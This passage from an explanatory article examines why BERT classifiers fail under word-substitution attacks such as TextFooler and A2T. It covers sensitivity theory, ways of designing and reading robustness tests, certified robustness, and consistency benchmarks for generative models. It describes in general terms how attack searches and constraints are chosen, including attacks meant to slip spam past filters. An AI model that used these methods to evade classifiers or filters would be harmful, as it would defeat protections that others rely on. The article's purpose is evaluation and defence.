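Real words have more than two alternatives, and most random replacements produce nonsense. Hahn and colleagues therefore use a language model to generate replacements that fit the context, and measure how much the output varies across them. In the film reviews, the sensitivity was 0 for "gorgeous", because every replacement kept the review positive, and 0.58 for "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior".

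They also allow changes to groups of words. Replacing one adjective in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" with a plausible alternative can't make the review negative, but replacing the whole phrase can. Block sensitivity is the highest total that can be reached by dividing the text into separate groups of words and adding up the variation that each group causes on its own. It was 0.93 for this review and 1.88 for the "painfully funny" one.

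Across 15 tasks, block sensitivity was low for sentiment and other simple text classification, but much higher for some inference and paraphrase tasks. In one example, a premise about Steve Jobs's resignation entails the hypothesis "Steve Jobs worked for Apple", and any one of five separate changes, such as "Apple" to "Google", would break the entailment. Inference was still more sensitive than sentiment when people supplied the labels instead of RoBERTa, so the difference isn't just an effect of brittle models.

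Hahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of sensitivity from brittleness. A task is sensitive if many small, natural changes to the input alter the correct answer, whereas a model is brittle if small changes alter its answer when the correct one stays the same. They also expect surface cues to make a dataset less sensitive than the task it represents. For instance, if the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label, changing the premise seldom changes the label.

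### Transformers prefer insensitive functions

BERT is a transformer, a network built from attention layers, and several studies have found that transformers tend to learn low-sensitivity functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on yes/no inputs. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025), Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues extended the comparison to images and text. They added random noise to the input vector of one token at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

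| Task | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC, paraphrases | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Quora, duplicate questions | 0.09 | 0.03 |

On MRPC, noise on one token changed RoBERTa's answer about once in 500 attempts. Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that low sensitivity limits the harm from random noise. For yes/no inputs, let S be the highest sensitivity that the function has anywhere. If each value stays as it is with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn at random, the answer changes with a probability of at most

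½ (1 − ρ^(S²))

With ρ = 0.9, that is 5% if S is 1 and 31% if S is 3. In tests on images, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to most kinds of damage, including blur and simulated weather, and training them to be less sensitive helped further.

In Wang and Lin's tests, TextFooler reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on MRPC, the same paraphrase task, from 87.0% to 6.1%, even though the points above seem to imply that BERT should be robust.

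The results probably differ mainly because noise is random, whereas an attacker picks the changes that do the most damage. In Mozes and colleagues' experiment, random synonyms did RoBERTa little harm, but the most damaging synonyms for randomly chosen words cut its accuracy by more than half. A function can have low average sensitivity even if nearly every text has a few changes that would alter its output. The models also differ, because Vasudeva and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, while Wang and Lin fine-tuned a pre-trained one. Finally, adding noise to a token's vector doesn't turn the token into another word, so stability under noise is weak evidence of stability under word substitution.

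Low sensitivity isn't always good. A classifier that gives every text the same answer has zero sensitivity. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) treats high sensitivity as desirable, since a single word can matter in a long context, as "not" often does. A preference for insensitive functions may therefore encourage over-stability, where a model is less sensitive than the task requires. BERT models are over-stable when they ignore a negation or keep their answers after the words are shuffled.

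The preference for less sensitive rules can also lead a model to the wrong rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn yes/no functions from noisy inputs. The rule that best predicts the answers from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule, and a transformer tends to learn it instead. A surface cue in a text dataset may have a similar effect, because a rule based on the cue is insensitive and right most of the time.

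It is unclear how far the theory applies to a model like BERT. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer fits a sensitive function on long inputs, small changes to its weights raise the error sharply. But the paper notes that this has no direct implications for performance on real data. The theory in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) implies that transformers should be effectively unable to learn a function called FIRST, but the paper reports that they do learn it at practical input lengths.

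### Where the accounts disagree

These explanations are compatible, and more than one could be true. They do make different predictions, however.

| Account | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Text separates meanings weakly | fine-tuned BERT fails most on synonyms that pre-trained BERT already represents as different |
| BERT lacks grounding | pictures or interaction with people improve robustness more than the same amount of extra text |
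| BERT learns shortcuts | changing only the labelled examples changes which swaps succeed, in line with the cues they contain |
| Transformers prefer low sensitivity | random swaps do little harm, and transformers resist them better than equally accurate recurrent networks |

The first prediction has held up poorly so far, since Chiang and Yogatama found almost no correlation between the two distances, though their measure was crude. The prediction about shortcuts is well supported for over-stability, where new labelled examples changed BERT's behaviour on HANS, but much less so for synonyms. The weak effect of random synonyms fits the preference for low sensitivity. Jin and colleagues' finding that BERT withstood TextFooler somewhat better than a recurrent network on short film reviews also fits loosely, although TextFooler's swaps were far from random and BERT was already more accurate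 before the attack.

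## How to design a robustness test for models like BERT

A BERT classifier's accuracy under attack on short film reviews can be 11.5% or about 77%, depending on which word swaps the test allows. Both figures are correct, but they support different claims about BERT, so anyone designing a test or interpreting its result has to start by identifying the claim being tested.

### The claim and the changes it allows

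| Claim | Changes to allow | What readers check | Swaps to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT doesn't recognise synonyms | synonyms that fit the sentence | the meaning is the same | random and most damaging |
| A spammer can get past this filter | anything that leaves the message usable | the message is still spam | most damaging |
| BERT stumbles over ordinary variation in wording | wordings that people really use | the label is the same | random |
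| BERT ignores words that matter | small edits that change the correct answer | the new label | random and most damaging |

A test of the first claim needs swaps like one reported in *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). A BERT classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence. Probably no reader would object to that swap. One such example proves that the fault exists, and the rest of the design measures how common it is.

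The rules for allowed changes have to be exact, and a paper's description of them may not match its code. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but the version in the public library TextAttack uses 0.5 because its programmers found that value in the original code. They also found an error in how the code checks sentence similarity. It should have calculated similarity as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between two sentence vectors, but it left out the division by π. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would accept any angle up to 90 degrees, while the code accepts only angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.88).

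### Who checks the altered texts

Automatic similarity scores are a poor measure of whether a word substitution preserves meaning, so people have to check at least a sample of the altered sentences. Skipping this step inflates attack success rates and may also produce the wrong ranking of models.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa with two versions of A2T, an attack fast enough to use during training. One version takes replacement words from counter-fitted word vectors and the other from a masked language model. On IMDB, the word-vector version succeeded more often against BERT (42.9%) than against RoBERTa (34.3%), but the masked-model version succeeded more often against RoBERTa (81.5%) than against BERT (76.6%). The same reversal occurred on all four datasets.

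Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the masked model's word substitutions change the correct label. If so, when RoBERTa, the stronger model, correctly changes its answer, the test counts this as an error. BERT misses the change and keeps its original answer, so it looks robust. A human check of the altered texts could settle whether Yoo and Qi are right.

A sample of 100 successful attacks is enough for a rough estimate of the share that readers accept as valid. If they accept 60, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points. Multiplying the attack success rate by the accepted share gives the share of texts with a valid attack. This is a lower limit on the model's weakness, because a search that stopped at an invalid text might have found a valid one if it had continued.

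### A typical swap or the worst one

Suppose a review has 200 valid versions and the model gets two of them wrong. The review counts as 99% correct in an average over all versions, but as a failure in a worst-case measure, where the model has to be right on every version. If every review were like this, the model would have 99% average accuracy and 0% worst-case accuracy.

Worst-case performance under word substitution matters to someone running a spam filter, but average performance matters more for claims about how BERT handles ordinary English. The average is easy to estimate from a random sample of valid swaps, without searching for the most damaging ones. Researchers who run an attack can report both with little extra work.

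### Search methods under equal rules

Attacks can't try every combination of word swaps, so each needs a search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of search method matters, using a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews and three sources of replacement words: counter-fitted word vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a knowledge base that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Each source had its own similarity checks.

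| Search | Success with word vectors | Success with WordNet | Success with HowNet | Queries (word vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 |
| Most important words first, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 |

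The beam search here keeps the eight best altered texts at each step instead of one. The particle swarm keeps 60 texts and repeatedly mixes each with the best ones found so far.

With TextFooler's search, the success rate ranged from 33.7% to 91.9% depending on the rules. With word vectors, it ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2% depending on the search, even though the particle swarm used over 300 times as many queries as the random order. A comparison that changes both the search and the rules can therefore be misleading. For example, random order with HowNet succeeds more often than a particle swarm with word vectors, but this doesn't show that random order is the better search.

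The genetic attack looked weak against BERT in Li and colleagues' comparison, probably because the attacks followed different rules. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues had compared it with TextFooler even though the two attacks used different filters. Under equal rules, the genetic search did better than TextFooler's with two of the three sources of candidates, though it needed many more queries.

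Random order also does better here than Jin and colleagues' results might suggest. TextFooler lost most of its effectiveness when they chose the words to replace at random, but they kept the share of replaced words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text.

A test should also state its query budget, or better, plot attack success against the number of queries. On film and business reviews, methods that start by ranking the words do well with few queries, but slower methods overtake them when more queries are allowed. An attacker whose account gets blocked after 100 messages can make far fewer queries than one with a copy of the model.

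### What TextAttack makes comparable

Yoo and colleagues ran these experiments with TextAttack, which builds every attack from four parts:

- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded
- a transformation, which proposes changes
- a set of constraints, which rejects some of them
- a search method, which decides what to try next

TextAttack builds each attack from four parts. A researcher can replace one part and keep the other three, so any difference in the results comes from that part. The library had 16 published attacks in 2020, and its documentation now lists 24.

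Running two of these ready-made attacks side by side is not a controlled comparison, because their settings differ. TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and *A2T*, for example, differ in almost every setting.

| Setting | TextFooler | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 50 | 20 |
| Minimum word similarity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Minimum sentence similarity (cosine) | 0.88 | 0.9, from a different encoder |
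| Verbs and nouns can replace each other | yes | no |
| Limit on changed words | none | 10%, or four words in short texts |
| How it ranks words | deletes each one | uses gradients |

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* reports that A2T is less effective than TextFooler. A2T's stricter rules are a more likely reason than the one the paper gives, which is that it is difficult to disturb a model's internal representations with gradients. A2T replaces words just as TextFooler does, and uses gradients only to decide which words to try first. When Yoo and colleagues compared ranking words by gradients with ranking them by deletion, as TextFooler does, under equal rules with word vectors on Yelp, the attacks succeeded 33.2% and 33.7% of the time, respectively.

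### The metric

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model gets right. An attack only needs to try those texts, and it leaves a share of them, 1 − attack success rate, still correct. Therefore

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The transfer-learning paper gives all three numbers for classifiers that detect gender bias in text.

| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
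|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | A2T | 78.0% | 25.4% | 58.2% |
| GPT-2 large | TextFooler | 78.0% | 66.7% | 26.0% |
| BERT | A2T | 76.8% | 25.4% | 57.3% |
| BERT | TextFooler | 76.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% |

For the first row, 0.780 × (1 − 0.254) = 0.582. The classifier that falls from 78.0% to 58.2% and 26.0% is GPT-2 large, not BERT, although BERT's results are close.

The identity can also reveal errors. For a BERT hate speech classifier, the same paper reports a clean accuracy of 78.3%, a TextFooler success rate of 87.1% and an accuracy under attack of 30.4%. The first two figures imply an accuracy under attack of 10.1%, so at least one of the three is wrong or is defined differently.

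A model's accuracy under attack can improve even as the attack's success rate rises. When the researchers trained GPT-2 medium on hate speech before fine-tuning it to detect gender bias, its clean accuracy rose from 74.3% to 80.7%. A2T's success rate also rose, from 24.2% to 27.1%, so the attack overturned a larger share of the model's correct answers. Accuracy under attack still improved, from 56.3% to 58.8%, because the model had more correct answers to begin with. Someone choosing a filter would therefore prefer the model with the extra training, even though its higher attack success rate makes it slightly more brittle.

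Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 29.3% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. This doesn't include the variation that McCoy and colleagues found on HANS between fine-tuned copies of BERT, so a test should cover several copies.

### A fresh attack for every model

Searching for word substitutions that cause errors takes time, so researchers are tempted to reuse the altered texts from an attack on one model to test others. This favours the models that weren't attacked. Suppose two models each get 10% of altered texts wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made only of texts the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally robust.

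Yoo and Qi's results show how large the effect can be. They trained BERT on texts altered by A2T, then tested it on 1,000 texts that TextFooler had already used to fool an ordinary BERT. They then ran TextFooler afresh on the new model.

| Dataset | New model's accuracy on the old texts | Fresh attack's success on ordinary BERT | Fresh attack's success on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
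| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| MR | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the new model corrected 87% of the old errors, but a fresh attack succeeded against it about as often as against ordinary BERT, so the training had mostly replaced one set of weak points with another.

A defence may have several parts, such as a detector for altered texts, a vote over random copies and the classifier itself. The attack in a test should query the whole system, because a real attacker would. Hauser and colleagues' test of voting did not fully do this. If the votes are random, the attack should repeat its queries and average the results. If the system's probabilities are all close to 0% or 100%, the tester should rescale them so that the search can compare the effects of different substitutions. If there is a detector, the attack should count as successful only when the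 answer is wrong and the detector does not flag the text. The report should also include how often the detector flags unaltered text.

The comparison needs as much thought as the attack. The natural way to test a defence is to compare the defended model with the same model given the same amount of training but no defence. A test of whether BERT has trouble with synonyms in particular should compare it with people reading the same altered texts, since clumsy wording can confuse people too.

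### Fixed test sets

With a fixed set of altered texts, testers don't need to run a new search, and people need to check each label only once. The best-known example is AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It has 4,978 test examples for five tasks. Automatic rules and human readers removed about 90% of the machine-made candidates.

AdvGLUE has a strong form of the selection problem because its word-level examples had to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. This makes the test easier for a newer model, so its lead over BERT will look larger than it is. The examples are still hard, though. A large ELECTRA model's average score fell from 93.2 on the original tasks to 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

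An AdvGLUE score also measures robustness to changes other than word substitution. Only about a quarter of the examples come from the three attacks that replace words with other words. The rest contain typing errors, rearranged sentences, irrelevant additions such as web links, or questions that people wrote to be difficult.

### Tests built around the correct answer

Contrast sets are built from the task rather than from a model's errors. According to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), a contrast set is a sample of texts close to an original, each with its own correct label. For "The film was never dull", an expert might write "The film was never interesting", which reverses the label, and "The film was never boring", which keeps it. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every text correctly, so it fails if it always gives the same label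 or changes its label after every edit.

Consistency requires a model to be right on every text in a set, so it is harder to achieve on larger sets. If a model has an independent 90% chance of being right on each of four texts, it will be consistent on only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the sets. Consistency scores from benchmarks with different set sizes therefore aren't comparable. The sets also take a lot of work to write, and an expert's few edits may miss the one word that would have caused an error.

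CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, works more like software testing. The tester lists abilities a model should have, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes templates that generate many examples of each. In one example, which Wang and colleagues included in AdvGLUE, the question is what Tony's profession is. The accompanying sentence states that Tony and Marilyn were executives but that Marilyn is now an assistant. The sentence answers the question, but the models under attack classified it as not containing the answer.

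CheckList includes a test type for each of BERT's two faults. An invariance test detects over-sensitivity by making a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a complaint about an airline, and counting how often the answer changes. A directional test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "I will never fly with them again", and counts how often the prediction becomes more positive. This detects some forms of over-stability, although a model that ignores the addition may still pass. Neither type needs the correct label of the original text, so testers can run them on unlabelled reviews, but a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

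### Robustness to linguistic rules

Word swaps cover only a small part of what readers can cope with. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, point out that a model may handle every synonym in "the movie was good" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing whole linguistic phenomena. A rule turns a text into others that show some phenomenon, such as negation, and the model is robust to that rule if

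average accuracy on the new texts ≥ ordinary accuracy − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. Unlike a synonym test, this allows the correct answer to change.

They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and tested it on texts from templates and on texts that people had written or collected.

| Phenomenon | BERT on template texts | BERT on human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79% | 86% |
| Mixed sentiment | 70% | 60% |
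| Sarcasm | 85% | 71% |

BERT was 90% accurate on ordinary reviews, so with a tolerance of three points, for example, it would fail all six tests. Several much smaller networks were about as accurate on ordinary reviews but scored only 40% to 56% on the template texts. The large difference between BERT and the smaller models was therefore not visible in their accuracy on ordinary reviews.

Some of the templates are questionable. One gives sentences like "This horror movie is not very bad" a positive label, but many people would take that as faint praise at best. If a template is used to generate a thousand examples, a mistake like this affects all of them, so human checking is at least as important here as it is for attacks.

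### Proving that no swap works

When an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. If a text has 20 replaceable words with five substitutes each, there are 6²⁰ possible texts, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, since each word can also stay as it is. Classifying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 100,000 years. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no allowed combination of substitutions changes the model's answer.

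One method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose each word vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier calculates the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2, answering "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| movie | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| picture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

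Across the three words, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest score in those ranges combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂:

2(0.5) − 3(0.3) − 0.2 = −0.1

This lowest score is below zero, so the method can't certify the answer, even though all three words give a positive score. The negative score comes from the point (0.5, 0.3), which is inside the ranges but doesn't represent a word. If the constant were 0 instead of −0.2, the lowest score would be 0.1, and a single calculation would certify the answer for every swap.

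In a deep network, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to certify anything. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. BERT's attention layers make the ranges harder to control because they multiply uncertain numbers together. The implementation that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used supported only fully connected and convolutional networks.

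Randomized smoothing turns a classifier into a vote over random copies of the text, in which each word becomes a random member of its own list of substitutes. The method uses only the classifier's outputs. If "film" and "movie" have the same list, swapping one for the other doesn't change the probability of any copy, so it can't change the true result of the vote.

If the lists only partly overlap, the effect is limited. Let q be the overlap between the two words' random replacements, where 1 means that they are identical. After k swaps with the same overlap, the probability of any answer can fall by at most 1 − qᵏ. With two labels, the answer is safe if

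p − (1 − qᵏ) > ½,

where p is the probability that a random copy gets the winning answer. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the left side is 0.56 for two swaps and 0.48 for three, so the guarantee covers two swaps but not three. In practice, the tester has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level such as 99.9%. This method works with BERT, but it certifies the vote and not BERT's answer to a single text.

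Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It complements an attack, because

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If the highest and lowest of the three numbers are close, the test nearly answers the question. All three must use the same model and the same allowed word swaps.

A robustness certificate covers only the word swaps on the tester's lists, not paraphrases, typing errors or synonyms the tester left out. It also doesn't show that the listed swaps are valid. If "bad" is listed as a substitute for "good", as can happen when the lists are built from word vectors, the certificate proves that the model's prediction stays the same when it should change.

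La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found that training with interval bounds mostly didn't help with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. On mixed sentiment, the accuracy of fully connected networks fell from 47% to about 29%. Convolutional networks improved on negation, from 38% to as much as 50%, but that is no better than guessing.

### Consistency in current generative models

A fine-tuned BERT normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same text. Generative models usually produce text with some randomness, so an answer may change even when the prompt does not. A test of a generative model therefore has to run each prompt several times to distinguish random variation from the effect of changing the prompt.

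*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 current models on 544 easy questions, some about text and some about images. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, clause order or picture details, and the correct answer can differ too, so a family is closer to a contrast set than to a set of synonym swaps.

Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

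C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but this chance is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
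| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Settings also matter, since GPT-6.2 Astra's consistent score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% with low reasoning effort.

Changes in wording account for only part of the shortfall from a perfect consistent score. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that the model sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four versions, so the models generally had the skill being tested. However, different models often failed on the same version, which suggests that some versions are harder.

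Most of the remaining errors have little to do with language. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and the nine best models were fully consistent on text-only families 83% to 97% of the time. But about 8% of wrong answers look like BERT's over-stability, because the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle after a key detail had been changed.

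These scores aren't comparable with BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, because nobody searched for the most damaging wording for each model. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, which makes the set harder than everyday use. They tested people on one question per family, with one try each, and people were right 90.8% of the time. At that rate, a person would get all four of four unrelated questions right only about 68% of the time, so the gap between single-try and consistent accuracy doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people.

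### A checklist for reading a robustness score

1. Is the claim about synonyms, about security, or about ordinary use? A high attack success rate with label-preserving swaps is no evidence that a model fails to recognise synonyms.
2. Are the exact rules available, preferably as code?
3. Did people check the altered texts, did they judge the meaning or the label, and what share did they reject?
4. Did the swaps come from a random sample or from a search for the worst case?
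5. How many queries did the search make, and did every model face the same search, rules and budget?
6. Do clean accuracy, attack success rate and accuracy under attack fit together?
7. Which models helped to select the test examples? Their scores will be too low compared with those of other models.
8. If there is a defence, did the attack run afresh against the complete system?
9. How many texts and how many fine-tuned copies does the score cover?
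10. How did people, or the same model without the defence, do on the same texts?
11. Does the study also include edits that should change the answer? A model that always gives the same answer is immune to every attack.
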